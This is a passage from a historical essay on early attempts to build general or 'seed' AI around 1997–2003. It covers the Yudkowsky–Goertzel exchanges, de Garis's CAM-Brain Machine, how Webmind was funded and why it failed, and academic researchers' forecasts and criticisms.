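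By October 2000 Yudkowsky and Goertzel had exchanged comments on SL4 about how to make an AI benevolent. Yudkowsky reported that they were putting off a fuller discussion until each had read the other's latest documents. He thought Goertzel expected an AI to grow more intelligent slowly, within an ordinary human economy. He hoped to convince Goertzel that a very rapid rise was more likely, or at least that it made sense to design for one. In April 2001 Goertzel wrote about "exponentially accelerating artificial superintelligence", though he still expected it to arrive step by step over several years.

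Goertzel, in return, called Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years, in a statement that appears at the front of the work. He and Pennachin also planned to include Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), the successor to CaTAI, in a book they were editing on approaches to general intelligence. When Goertzel commented on the paper in April 2002, he objected to some of its vocabulary, among other things. Yudkowsky used "perceptual" for mental images that did not come from the senses, and Goertzel accepted this only if Yudkowsky stated the unusual meaning explicitly.

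Goertzel believed that an AI would pick up many abstract patterns of thought from people simply by interacting with them in a shared environment. In June 2002, Yudkowsky asked what kind of algorithm could extract such patterns from a record of what people said. Goertzel replied that the generic schema-learning mechanism in Novamente, the system he was building to succeed Webmind, would do it, "with appropriate parameter settings".

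That answer relied on the least proven part of the design. A year earlier, Goertzel had described schema learning as one of the most computationally intractable parts of the engine, and parameter tuning as one of three big obstacles to finishing it. The same question applied to Yudkowsky's own design, since he had not shown how a program would form even the symbol for three billiard balls.

Shared belief in the goal seems to have made these two gentler with each other. Neither questioned whether the other's project could succeed within years, though an outsider would have asked that first. They may also have been polite for simpler reasons, since they read each other's work, wrote on the same small list and had something to gain from being taken seriously. In July 2001 Yudkowsky described himself as "basically friendly toward people, unremittingly harsh toward ideas", a motto he followed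 more strictly with Hugo de Garis.

### De Garis's brain machine

De Garis, an Australian researcher, had led a group in Japan that designed the CAM-Brain Machine before moving to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels. The machine evolved small neural networks directly in programmable chips. De Garis, Buller and colleagues (2001) reported in *Initial evolvability experiments on the CAM-brain machines (CBMs)* that it could evolve a module of about 1,000 neurons in a few seconds, over 100 generations of 100 candidates. Those 10,000 tests would take almost 14 hours at the five seconds per test that Thompson had needed for his tone detector.

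People still had to decide what each module should do and how to score it, then connect as many as 64,000 modules by hand to make an artificial brain of 75 million neurons. In December 1997 a member of the Extropians list posted *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains*, which gave de Garis's forecast of a billion artificial neurons by 2001. Even a full machine would have had less than a tenth of that number. De Garis and colleagues wrote that the individual modules had to evolve well enough before anyone could build a brain from them, and they were still reporting their first tests of module evolution on the hardware.

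When the list discussed the machine in January 2000, Yudkowsky pointed out that the human brain has hundreds of regions with different local structures, a complicated plan for communication between them, and ways of learning that add further detail. Unless de Garis could build equal richness into his network, "he'll just wind up with a big honkin' earthworm". Ramez Naam searched de Garis's website for such a plan and found almost nothing on how the modules would connect, and nothing on how de Garis would score them. Leitl, who considered de Garis's methods the most likely to succeed, did not understand the manual assembly either.

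These objections identified the weak point. De Garis had automated the design of the small parts, but people still had to design the architecture of the whole brain, and nobody knew how. Yudkowsky added in the same message that he had recently come to believe software, not hardware, would determine when the Singularity came.

Goertzel was kinder in his profile *Hugo de Garis*, writing that the machine did its one job as fast as 10,000 ordinary computers and was "surely a huge boon to AI research". But he also saw the problem with scoring. A user had to specify exactly which outputs the network should give for which inputs, and learning to deal with other minds has no such set of right answers. He thought the machine might serve as a component of the Webmind engine, much as he had found a place for Wang's ideas.

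De Garis had already conceded most of his critics' points. He told Goertzel that real AI was "still many decades away", that nobody knew how the brain stored a memory, and that researchers would probably have to scan brains in detail first. He did not claim that his small group was about to produce a superhuman machine, and his short-term plan was to build a robot kitten. He did expect superhuman machines eventually, and even a world war over whether to build them, so Yudkowsky's insult was a fair account of where the hardware might lead.

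De Garis had little chance to test what Starlab's machine could do. In August 2002 Broderick (2002), in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*, forwarded de Garis's account of what happened. The machine often cut off the power in the laboratory's first building. It worked after a move to better premises, but the engineer who had built it switched it off over the Internet in a dispute about payment. De Garis had seen it running for about a month. It evolved modules in seconds, as he had promised, but the project ended before he could find out whether a large number of them would do anything intelligent together.

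### Grading self-modification

In February 2002 members of SL4 discussed how to recognise progress towards a seed AI. Goertzel suggested three grades of self-modification, using the brain as an analogy. A system of the first grade changes its high-level ways of learning but not its low-level mechanisms, like a student who finds a better way to study. A system of the second grade is like a brain that can add new chemical messengers or change how its neurons conduct signals. A system of the third is like a brain that can replace its neurons with something entirely different.

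In Yudkowsky's own terms, the first grade was "weak" self-improvement, or ordinary learning, and the other two were "strong". He repeated the argument he had made to Hanson in 1998, that neither human culture nor biological evolution shows how a mind that redesigns itself would develop. He now wrote that such a mind might grow more slowly than an exponential curve at first and faster than one later, and he gave both phases equal weight.

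Goertzel's scale grades changes by how deep they go, not by whether they help. EURISKO ranks above the student because it could edit the instructions that controlled it, even though those edits produced bugs.

Christian Szegedy, writing from the University of Bonn, asked for something more exact. Goertzel had said that he could express the differences between the three grades mathematically, perhaps the following month. Szegedy doubted it. He argued that almost any reasonably complex system can compute whatever any other can, given enough time and memory, so the grades could differ only in efficiency. To show such a difference, Goertzel would have to describe some relevant tasks precisely, choose a measure of efficiency, and prove that the grades differed on it. Proofs that a task cannot take less than a certain time are extremely hard to find, and Szegedy thought that specialists would already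 be talking about them if Goertzel had any.

He was right about the mathematics, but builders did not need a proof. They could have timed two programs on the same tasks and the same computer. Szegedy's first two requirements, a defined task and a measure, were therefore the useful ones, and Goertzel's grades met neither.

In another message in the thread, Samantha Atkins quoted Goertzel's plan for a real experiment with Novamente, the successor to the Webmind engine, which he had called three-quarters finished ten months earlier. Novamente would begin by rewriting its own schema, in a language named Sasha after the late Chislenko, and would leave its C++ source code alone. The first-draft schema would run about 100 times slower than equivalent C++ programs, and Goertzel hoped to reduce this to about 10 times. He accepted the slowness because it kept the complexity manageable. The experiment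 seems closest to the first grade on Goertzel's own scale, a grade Yudkowsky had just classed as learning.

Leitl thought it was a mistake to give up speed at the start and doubted that a team could handle much more complexity than one person. Atkins answered that it could if someone divided the system into parts that were simple enough and interacted simply enough. Webmind's modules made sense separately, but hundreds of parameters governed how they behaved together. Leitl had no faith in the method, and in October 2000 he had ridiculed Goertzel's speculations about a society of Webminds almost line by line. But the prospect of a result softened him, and he asked Goertzel to report how the self-modification went, calling it "a genuinely interesting experiment".

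### Tests the builders would accept

None of the builders wanted to guide their work by the Turing test, which a program passes if people cannot tell its conversation from a human's. Chris McKinstry came closest to relying on it. He defended his system, GAC, on the Extropians list in July 2001, and Yudkowsky's reply quotes him refusing to disclose how GAC matched patterns. McKinstry argued that this secrecy should not matter to anyone who valued the Turing test, which excludes knowledge of a program's inner workings.

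Yudkowsky's milestones required somebody to look inside the program and confirm that general machinery had produced its tic-tac-toe moves. This was a reasonable condition, since a few lines of code can play the game perfectly and a win alone would mean nothing. But it meant that an outsider could not have judged the result from a demonstration.

Goertzel wanted the finished engine to seem intelligent and self-aware to most intelligent people, "including computer scientists". He thought an IQ test for such programs would have to wait until there were many of the same type. An advantage of his standard is that believers would not be the only judges. But people's impressions of a talking program are unreliable, and the standard applied only to a finished system, so an investor or a rival could not have used it in April 2001 to judge whether the engine was three-quarters complete.

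Wang's definition would have made a better test of unfinished programs. A judge could have given each of them an unfamiliar problem, the same computer and too little time, and compared the answers. Goertzel (2002) chose to compare designs instead. On 20 May 2002 he circulated *Questions about any Would-Be AGI System*, a preliminary list of questions for people building general intelligence. He admitted it was "a bit biased" towards his own approach and asked for comments on the questions first. Later he would answer them for Novamente and try to persuade the other designers to do the same.

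## What investors and donors paid for

The people the builders asked for money had to decide without any such test. Some of them paid, but that doesn't prove they took the claims seriously. Suppose a finished thinking machine would repay an investor 500 times over. The investment breaks even if the chance of success is one in 500, so someone who expects the project to fail can still sensibly buy a share. An investor may also have no opinion about general intelligence and believe only that a side product will sell, that the founders are clever enough to find something that will, or that other people will soon pay more for the shares.

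### "Something to talk about"

Goertzel started looking for venture capital in 1997 with Lisa Pazer, a former Wall Street analyst who became the company's first chief executive, but they found none. In early 1998 Pazer's family put in enough to last about three months. Tom Petzinger then wrote about the company in the Wall Street Journal, and wealthy readers sent money that kept it going for another half-year. When that ran low, the friend who had introduced Goertzel to Petzinger made a substantial loan. In early 1999 the company got an investment from a small Chicago venture firm, where one of the partners was a friend of Pazer's brother-in-law. According to Goertzel, money reached the bank more than once a couple of hours before the payroll cheques had to go out.

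Most of these backers therefore came through relatives, friends or a newspaper. Goertzel thought only a few of the private investors understood what he was trying to do. He named two, Frank Mosca and Terry Marks, both psychologists and friends of his. Mosca had his own theory of the mind. The rest, he wrote, paid because the founders "looked like really smart people doing really cool stuff" in the middle of the Internet bubble. One investor said that whether the software would work depended on what "work" meant, but was sure it would do something interesting.

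A partner in the Chicago firm pitched Webmind to such people as "the best cocktail party investment you'll ever see", because they would have something to talk about whether it succeeded or failed. He said they would be rich if the company built a thinking machine and predicted the markets, and if it failed, they could say they had been in on "a really interesting swindle".

Goertzel wrote this a week after the company closed, when he had a reason to describe his backers as people who had never understood the project, because their departure would then not count against his design. But the joke embarrasses him too, which makes his account easier to believe. The joke shows what the partner thought would persuade people, and it would hardly have persuaded anyone who considered success likely.

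The Chicago investors wanted to put in more money than the company wished to accept, because they thought it needed a larger reserve. Goertzel and his colleagues expected revenue sooner and tried to persuade them to invest less. The investors were more cautious about the small-team claim than the team was, at least about how soon it could support itself.

### Selling a market predictor

The company needed something to sell until the AI was finished. When Pazer worked as an analyst, one group of her colleagues studied prices while another, in a separate room, read the news. She asked Goertzel whether his software could combine the two kinds of analysis. He told her this was easy compared with building human-level intelligence.

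The trade journalist John Rogers described the resulting pitch, probably in late 1998. The company had run five trading models on ordinary numerical data, then added data that Webmind extracted from text. It claimed that the added data raised profits by between 300% and more than 1,100%, and the share of winning trades from 57% to about 84%. These percentages don't measure how much money the models made. A profit that grows from $1,000 to $12,000 has risen by 1,100%, and a trader who wins $1 on each of 84 trades but loses $6 on each of the other 16 loses $12 overall.

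Banks and funds were sensibly cautious about buying a market predictor. Goertzel found it "close to impossible" to convince anyone that one worked, because the field was full of frauds and of clever people who had fooled themselves. Eleven months of real-time "paper trading", in which a system makes imaginary trades at actual prices, came too late to help the company.

Andy Siciliano was better qualified than most to judge the Market Predictor. He had traded derivatives since 1983 and had run large trading operations at Swiss Bank Corporation, where he arranged the bank's exclusive deal with the Prediction Company, a computer forecasting firm. By Goertzel's account, he left after his group at the merged bank, UBS, lost hundreds of millions of dollars on Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that relied on advanced mathematics. Goertzel and Pazer tried to persuade him to start a fund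 based on the Market Predictor. He declined at first because he wanted to be in the Internet business, but he offered to become chief executive and invest a substantial sum.

Intelligenesis (1999), as the company was then called, announced his appointment on 22 April 1999. It said it would sell to financial firms first while continuing the core AI work, and would release Webmind 1.0 by the end of the year. Investors could check its progress against that date, and more than a year after the deadline the team had reached only version 0.5.

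The plan to concentrate on finance did not last either. Goertzel (2001) later explained in *Cognitive Bioscience*, an appeal to members of SL4, that investors valued financial funds at twice their earnings and Internet companies at "infinity times earnings". An Internet company could be worth a great deal without earning anything, so in 1999 Webmind moved into tools for managing online information. It first tried to sell a program that sorted messages about shares, then a general document classifier. Customers included the American office of a large Swiss bank and NetCurrents, which sold reports on what people were saying online about particular companies.

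The switch is the clearest evidence that the rising market influenced what Webmind did as well as who invested in it. It had nothing to do with which product would bring general intelligence closer. Goertzel added that Webmind "never had a credible business model". He was then raising money for a new company and wanted to distinguish it from the old one, but he had little reason to invent such a damaging admission about a company he had founded.

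### What investors remembered about AI

Investors had already been through an AI boom in the 1980s, when they financed companies that sold expert systems, which are programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow problem, and companies that built computers to run the programming language Lisp. Phillips's MIT master's thesis, *If It Works, It's Not AI* (1999), drew on more than twenty interviews to explain why most of these companies disappointed their investors.

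| Company | What it sold | Money raised | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolics | Lisp computers | Over $70 million | Bankrupt in January 1993 |
| Lisp Machines Inc. | Lisp computers | $40 million | Bankrupt in April 1987 |
| Palladian | Programs that advised managers | Over $20 million | Closed in May 1989 |
| Carnegie Group | Expert systems, mostly made to order | $11 million by 1986 | No profit by 1989; sold for $35 million in 1998 |

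In 1986, forecasts of the AI market for 1990 ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion. Actual revenues averaged around $400 million. Palladian charged $136,000 a copy for a program that helped plan manufacturing, and within the year it sold the whole product to Carnegie Group for $30,000. Webmind reportedly spent about $20 million before it closed, roughly as much as Palladian.

Phillips blamed these failures on the way the companies were run and on competition from ordinary computers, not on the impossibility of machine intelligence. Professors and their students had founded many of the companies and cared more about the technology than about customers' problems. They wrote programs in Lisp, which corporate computer departments could not maintain or easily connect to their own databases. They thought they were selling finished products, but each customer needed months of help to make one work.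 Ordinary computers also became cheaper and caught up with the specialized ones. An investor who remembered these failures had good reason to distrust AI companies as businesses, but little evidence about whether machine intelligence was possible.

Even so, Phillips wrote that most financiers avoided "artificial intelligence" firms in the early 1990s. Patrick Winston, a former director of MIT's AI Laboratory, had helped found the scheduling company Ascent Technology in 1986. Phillips suggested that his connection with the laboratory might have put off venture capitalists who were "still scared of the AI concept". Winston supervised her thesis and was her source for the company's history, so her account of Ascent reflects one founder's view.

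Companies that used AI techniques could still raise money if they sold a solution to a particular problem. i2 Technologies, whose software planned factories' production and supplies, was worth about $1.8 billion in April 1999. William Janeway, an investment banker, had already told a conference at MIT in 1983 that the parts of AI worth financing might be those that no longer counted as AI.

Webmind advertised its AI openly and still raised money, despite the memory of the 1980s. But its backers were private individuals and one small firm, whereas Palladian had attracted Kleiner Perkins, Venrock and Morgan Stanley. Perhaps the leading venture firms had learned to stay away. They may equally have turned Webmind down because its proposal was vaguer, since Palladian had at least begun with a definite product for finance directors. Goertzel thought that in 1997 he and Pazer lacked "a good enough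 story".

Webmind then repeated several of the mistakes that Phillips described. After it sold the classifier to a customer, its engineers and scientists would spend weeks or months working on the customer's data for free. Goertzel realised late that this help could bring in as much as the software licences. He was puzzled that the classifier's accuracy did not win more orders, and concluded that he should have hired better marketers, even if that meant giving up a few of his "mad scientist" engineers.

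He also wished he had asked for five years' money at the start, as designers of new chips sometimes could. Sponsors did occasionally pay for that long. The consortium where Cyc began supported it for ten years, although by 1993 several funders were complaining about overheads of 300%, and the consortium decided to end the project the following year. Apple, the drug company Glaxo and the National Security Agency later gave Lenat's new company money. These sponsors might find a use for a large store of knowledge even if it never became a mind, while a half-finished Webmind engine was much less likely to be useful.

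### The money stops

By 2000 Webmind depended on money from Siciliano and his associates, one of whom was a major Asian financier. At its largest it had 130 employees. That summer an overseas media company agreed to invest, use the software in its own systems and help sell it in its home country. It was therefore at least as interested in the products as in the thinking machine. Negotiations lasted eight months. According to Webmind, the investor withdrew while the two companies were arranging to wire the money.

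Siciliano's circle offered another round of funding, but much of it fell through when a minor scandal about one of the investors reached the news. Meanwhile, the Internet companies that had shown interest in Webmind's products were laying off staff. Webmind's debts made it even less attractive to new investors, since part of their money would go to old creditors.

Goertzel believed that the media company had reacted to the state of the American technology market. If he was right, we can learn as little about general intelligence from its departure as from the arrival of the newspaper readers in 1998. These investors had never assessed the engine, so they could not have lost faith in it. But the project's slow progress also mattered. Goertzel acknowledged that a program that could hold a human-level conversation in early 1999 would probably have saved the business, or at least let him sell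 the company for "a tidy sum".

By 23 June 2001 Goertzel had a new plan, in which Cognitive Bioscience, a company of about a dozen former Webmind staff, would adapt the AI to analyse data on which genes and proteins are active in cells. He invited members of SL4 to invest between $1,000 and $1 million. He expected the company to become profitable about a year after raising $1 million, and forecast revenues of $20 million to $80 million or more in 2003.

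He had some technical reasons for choosing biology. It offered large amounts of varied data, and a program could interpret most of it without human common sense. But biology was the third market in about three years for much the same design, after finance and the Internet. A general intelligence ought to be useful in all three, so the changes were consistent with his theory. They also followed investors' tastes, and neither of the first two businesses had shown that the design was general.

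Goertzel led with the prospect of profit even when he asked the people most sympathetic to his goal for money. Readers who preferred to support research could instead donate to the Real AI Institute, a nonprofit he had founded. He concentrated on the biology company because his preliminary inquiries suggested that it would be "much easier to fund".

### Gifts

A donor gets no shares, so a gift is usually better evidence of belief in the goal than an investment is. Such gifts were hard to get. In March 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that he thought the Extropians list had some wealthy readers, and suggested a post about what people would be interested in funding, perhaps including business ideas. Lyle Burkhead replied that he had tried this almost three years earlier and got "No response". Yudkowsky regretfully agreed with him that Extropians were not interested in making money. He added that Singularitarians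 had to be interested in it because they had less money than time or brains.

Burkhead's appeal concerned business ideas in general and came two years before the first version of CaTAI, so the silence he described was not a judgment of seed AI. It does show that enthusiasm for the distant future on an email list did not readily lead to funding.

The Singularity Institute offered donors no product. On 8 April 2001, six days after Webmind closed, Yudkowsky (2001) announced in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* that donations would now be tax-deductible and could be made by cheque or PayPal. The Foresight Institute reported that the Singularity Institute was beginning to promote benevolent AI to others, in addition to its analytical work. A donation could therefore reflect fear of badly designed AI as easily as confidence that Yudkowsky would build a good one.

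*SIAI An Examination* (2011), a prospective donor's study of the Institute's tax returns from 2002 onwards, attributed a marked rise in donations from 2006 onwards to new large contributors. In 2007 three of them gave a total of $323,000, including $125,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. That was about what Yudkowsky's *Plan*, written seven years earlier, had proposed to spend each year on two full-time developers.

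Goertzel found a large donor sooner. In 2001 a cognitive scientist who had worked for him at Webmind and a computer scientist introduced him to Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who supported several well-known scientists and was later convicted of sex offences. Goertzel writes in *Goertzel vs Epstein* that one of Epstein's foundations gave the University of New Mexico about $100,000, including overheads, for a one-year research fellowship for him. He reconstructed this figure mainly from old emails. Mycroft's newspaper investigation, *Epstein funded AI pioneer, helped him get HK$8.9 million in Hong Kong*, used documents released by the US Justice Department to confirm that Epstein funded Goertzel, but the sums it reports are from 2010 to 2015.

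Goertzel recalled that Epstein asked better questions about the AI than most potential backers did. Epstein also asked why the work was not already well funded if it was so great. The question made Goertzel uncomfortable, but it was not a good test of the work. If every backer waits for others to pay first, a lack of money shows only that everyone is waiting. Once a newspaper column or a rich friend brings in the first few backers, the rest may follow without learning anything new about the work.

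Epstein may have believed in the goal, but Goertzel later concluded that he also cultivated scientists because associating with them made him look respectable. A university fellowship could do that whether or not the research succeeded, much as the Chicago partner's customers would have a story to tell either way.

Some of the strongest support came from the engineers who kept working on the engine without pay after Webmind closed. Some lived on savings or a spouse's income, while others had jobs and worked on it in the evenings. They knew the code, and in Goertzel's experience the people closest to the engine were the most convinced it would succeed, while some of the other staff resented what it had cost. The engineers were also attached to years of their own work and hoped a new company would hire them.

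Their unpaid labour was valuable. Goertzel calculated that $100,000 would pay six Brazilian engineers for six months. At that rate, thirty of them working full time for six months would have cost $500,000, five times Epstein's grant. They could not work unpaid for long. In his June appeal, Goertzel said he could not wait for the bankruptcy to be settled before raising money, because "all of us who are now working for free need to eat".

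## What academic AI researchers said

Between 1997 and 2003, academic AI researchers discussed human-level machines in public, but hardly ever seed AI. Most were responding to two books published in 1999, Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and one by Moravec. Others were responding to Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who took such forecasts seriously enough that in 2000 he called in *Wired* magazine for limits on dangerous technology.

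Kurzweil and Moravec expected human-level machines between about 2030 and 2040, based on the progress of whole industries. A researcher who thought those dates too early would presumably have thought the same of Yudkowsky's date of 2010, but accepting them did not imply agreeing that a small team could get there first.

### Twenty-three pioneers look back

In January 2000 the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* printed *AI's greatest trends and controversies*, a feature edited by Hearst and Hirsh (2000). They asked people who had worked in AI during its formative years to each write a few paragraphs on the most notable trend or controversy in the field's development. The 23 contributors (Davis, Boden and colleagues, 2000) included Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon, John McCarthy of Stanford, Nils Nilsson, Judea Pearl and Rodney Brooks, the head of MIT's AI laboratory. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher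 who argued that AI was impossible, also contributed.

The editors had asked contributors about the past, not for forecasts, and found some optimistic and others pessimistic. American Heritage quoted two remarks from "a recent roundtable", almost certainly this one, without naming the speakers. One was that AI "moves very slowly" as a science, uncovering the difficulties and showing why every promising mechanism falls short. The other was that it is now hard to see "how we would have missed the vast complexities".

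A journalist picked these remarks for an article about AI's retreat from its early promises, so they may not be typical of the 23. But they describe how researchers had repeatedly thought of a mechanism that seemed adequate, built it and found out what it lacked. Yudkowsky had not had that experience because he had not yet built his mechanism.

Nilsson had made a related point in his 1999 lecture. Menzies reports that he argued the easy work in AI was over. His examples were A*, a method of finding the shortest path to a goal, and STRIPS operators, which describe an action by what must be true beforehand and what it changes. Nilsson had helped to invent both. He thought researchers would now have to know a lot about neighbouring disciplines, including statistics, linguistics and neuroscience. Hanson had similarly told Yudkowsky in 1998 that researchers find the big ideas early. Even if only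 the academic route had become harder, as Yudkowsky could have answered, a team of two or even a dozen would have had trouble covering all the disciplines Nilsson listed.

### Fusion power and "brain seconds"

On 1 April 2000, Douglas Hofstadter held a public symposium at Stanford, "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?", which brought Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec together with their critics. He had organised earlier symposia there on whether computers were approaching human creativity, and Stanford News Service's *Frontiers of computer intelligence subject of symposia* described him as a "vocal critic" of several major AI projects. The webcast's description, reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Controversial spiritual robots debate now online*, included the question "Reasonable fact or complete fiction?" about Kurzweil's and Moravec's 1999 books. One audience member, writing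 in The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), put the attendance at 700 to 800.

In a report to the Extropians list three days after the panel, Mike Linksvayer noted that Hofstadter had invited nobody who believed intelligence requires a biological brain. The panelists therefore argued about when and how machines would become intelligent, and their discussion is not evidence of how many academics thought this would never happen.

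Moravec described a slow, commercial route to robots that can reason. In *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, a transcript published by organism.earth, he rated a computer of 1,000 MIPS as about equal to a guppy. Research robots could already find their way along corridors but got lost or stuck about once a day. He expected better maps to let them run for months without such failures, which would make a robot vacuum cleaner practical before 2010. General-purpose household robots would follow, at first with roughly the abilities of a lizard and about ten years later with those of a mouse. Later generations would rehearse their actions in simulation and finally reason about them. He expected the whole sequence to take thirty or forty years, with a large industry making small improvements. Someone could accept this forecast and still think that Yudkowsky's project had no chance.

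John Holland, who had devised the genetic algorithm, did not believe the claim. By Linksvayer's account, he argued that people understood little about intelligence and would not get far without much better theory. He compared machine intelligence to fusion power, which would be extremely useful but still did not work after five decades and billions of dollars because the theory was not good enough.

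Holland's comparison with fusion was, if anything, too kind to AI, because fusion researchers could at least measure how much energy they put in and got out, whereas nobody in AI could measure how close the field was to building a mind. His objection fits Yudkowsky better than it fits Moravec, who hoped that small commercial improvements would make up for a lack of theory. Yudkowsky agreed that a theory had to come first, and less than seven weeks after the symposium he announced that one now existed.

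Kurzweil said at Stanford that something like Moore's law applied to software as well as hardware. When Holland asked about this, Kurzweil mentioned only better development tools. Later that year, in Edge's *One Half a Manifesto*, Jaron Lanier described a "reverse Moore's Law" by which software gets slower and more bloated as processors get faster and memory gets cheaper. He admitted this was not entirely fair, since speech recognition and translation had improved. Bloated office software is also poor evidence, because it reflects what companies can get away with selling rather than the best that programmers can write.

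Lanier had a better argument about speed. He observed that germs quickly adapt to new drugs but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. Similarly, a programmer can write a small web program in a hurry, but it will look much like other programs written in a hurry. He suggested that fast change may have to be shallow, though two examples cannot establish this. He was not discussing seed AI, but if he was right, a program might rapidly make itself more efficient and still take years to acquire a new kind of ability.

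John Koza, whose genetic programming had matched patented inventions, gave the most quantitative objection. He had found that evolving a program to imitate a tiny aspect of human perception or intelligence, perhaps equal to one second of brain activity, took about 10¹⁵ operations, an amount of computing he called a "brain second". Linksvayer warned that he was hazy about the details.

If each operation took one instruction, Koza's own cluster, which ran at about 350,000 MIPS, would need some 48 minutes for one brain second. A 16-hour waking day has 57,600 seconds, so the cluster would need more than five years to get through one waking day's worth of brain seconds.

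This calculation exaggerates the difficulty because a person does not use a new skill every second. Kurzweil pointed out that a program has to learn a behaviour only once, and people can then copy it without limit. On the Extropians list, Billy Brown added that somebody was already building a machine capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second for about $100 million, and that $1 million machines should match it in a decade or so. Robert Bradbury thought that evolving a skill on general-purpose hardware was bound to be expensive, but that researchers could put the skill on a cheap chip once they understood it. Brown conceded that putting the evolved parts together would be harder, and Bradbury that the real challenge lay in whatever chooses between their results.

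Koza's figure is therefore stronger evidence against Leitl's plan to breed an intelligence than against Yudkowsky's plan to write one, because a programmer who knows how a skill works does not have to search for a program that performs it.

### Who would pay

On 19 October 2000 Carnegie Mellon University opened a computer centre named after Herbert Simon and his colleague Allen Newell. To mark the opening, it held a conference on whether computers would help or hinder building a good world by 2050. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* (2000) described the speakers as "mostly true believers", who expected computers to equal or surpass human reasoning within fifty years. They argued mainly about whether the machines would obey people or destroy them.

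This gathering should not be treated as a sample of academic opinion. The magazine did not report a vote, and of the seven speakers it named, three were Kurzweil, Moravec and Joy, whose forecasts were being debated, and a fourth was the novelist Arthur C. Clarke.

Raj Reddy, the founder of the university's Robotics Institute, predicted that none of the forecasts of Joy, Kurzweil or Moravec would come true, because he did not think society would "invest billions of dollars to create robots that exceed human capabilities". He was more optimistic about other technology, and expected that a recording of everything a person says and does from birth to death would one day cost less than a pizza.

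Reddy's objection depended on superhuman machines costing billions. Yudkowsky would have agreed that nobody was about to spend that much, which was one reason to look for a cheaper method. Reddy's argument applied to him only if a small team could not do the work, which was the point in dispute.

David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, objected to the method. He said that a computer would not think until it could imitate the whole range of human mental life, including emotions and dreams, and that programmers would first have to work out "how to get it to hallucinate". He also rejected the comparison of the mind to software, because a program can run on different computers but one person's mind cannot run on another's brain. That may be true of people, but it does not show that a machine needs dreams to program well, and a seed AI could improve its own code while lacking most of human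 mental life.

Simon was more careful than he had once been. He told the audience that people's task was to make the future, not predict it. He thought robots would one day beat humans in a ninety-minute football match, but Scientific American gave no date.

### "If only we knew how to program them"

Bruce Buchanan of the University of Pittsburgh, president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American society, thought that AI researchers had learned to be careful. Janega (2000), reporting on the association's August meeting, recalled that researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had boasted that computers would hold fluent conversations by 2000. Public interest fell when computers did not. According to Buchanan, researchers learned from this that they needed much more computing power and should deliver results before promising them.

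The products discussed at the meeting were modest. Buchanan described a dishwasher that would decide how dirty the dishes were. Ron Brachman of AT&T Labs thought telephone support lines that could talk a customer through a simple fault were "this close". Chuck Thorpe of Carnegie Mellon named two ultimate goals, to make technology natural and unobtrusive and to understand how people think, and neither was to build a program that would surpass people.

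Buchanan's advice makes researchers' public modesty harder to interpret, because a professor who privately expected human-level AI in twenty years had good professional reasons to talk publicly about modest applications such as dishwashers. But the advice was also a fair standard for judging the small projects, which had delivered little despite their large promises.

McCarthy, who had helped to found the field, disliked this retreat to useful products. In the abstract of a 1998 lecture, *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, he called progress slow but definite. He complained that the slow progress and the demand for applications had led many people to redefine AI so that humans would always do part of the task, which he thought was especially harmful to students. In 2000, the University of Toronto announced a talk by McCarthy and printed his complaint that "too much AI these days is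 oriented to short term applications". He divided the remaining work into problems of knowledge, such as how to express facts about space and the consequences of actions, and problems of search.

McCarthy gave his fullest answer about dates in a later revision of his question-and-answer page for the public, *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007). He wrote that a few people hoped to reach human-level intelligence by writing many more programs of the existing kind and collecting vast stores of facts. Most researchers, however, believed that "new fundamental ideas are required", so nobody could predict when it would happen. He thought that computers thirty years earlier had been "fast enough if only we knew how to program them", so he did not see hardware as the obstacle. Kurzweil and Moravec had been asked at Stanford whether another century of knowledge would allow a mind to run on the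 computers of 2000, and both had seemed to think that those machines were too small and slow.

If McCarthy was right, a small team had some chance, because the new idea that was needed might occur to anyone and would not require a supercomputer. But nobody could predict when it would come, so nobody could set a date such as 2010 or mid-2002. His position therefore supports the small-team claim more than Moravec's does, though it gives less support to any particular date.

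McCarthy also came closest to discussing seed AI itself. To the question of whether an AI system could raise itself to higher and higher levels of intelligence by thinking about AI, he answered "I think yes," but added that AI had not reached the level at which the process could begin. Gingell had raised much the same difficulty on the Extropians list. Both men accepted that a program could improve itself but doubted that anyone knew how to write the first version.

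Marvin Minsky criticized his colleagues more harshly. In a 2003 speech at Boston University, quoted by Dr. Dobb's Journal (2006), he said that AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s". In a Usenet post that May, *"father" of A.I. bashes kids*, rick++ (2003) pointed out a Wired article in which Minsky attacked the field's direction. Minsky replied with what he had told the reporter, saying the article had left out the important parts.

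He gave a different reason for the failure of each main approach. Expert systems worked, but programmers had to start almost from scratch on every new problem because the systems lacked common sense. "Baby machines", which were supposed to learn from experience, began with inadequate ways of learning. "You cannot teach algebra to a cat," he wrote. Evolved programs and neural networks could not examine what they had done and change their approach. Logical systems were too precise to reason by analogy. Robot builders had wasted students' time on faulty connections and worn joints. He praised only Douglas Lenat, for concentrating on common-sense knowledge, but he thought even Lenat's Cyc system knew far too little to compete with a child of two or three.

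Yudkowsky would have welcomed much of what Minsky said. Minsky thought programs of the time most lacked the ability to reflect on their own thinking, which a seed AI was meant to have. But Minsky also listed five reasons for failure, and a new design would have to avoid all of them at once. The two men also disagreed about Lenat's work on Cyc, which Yudkowsky considered a waste.

The critics of specialisation also disagreed on a remedy. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes Rodney Brooks as also complaining of "a retreat into specialized subproblems". His answer was to build robots that dealt directly with the physical world, as insects do. Minsky considered similar work a waste of students' time.

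### Impossible, far off, or the wrong method

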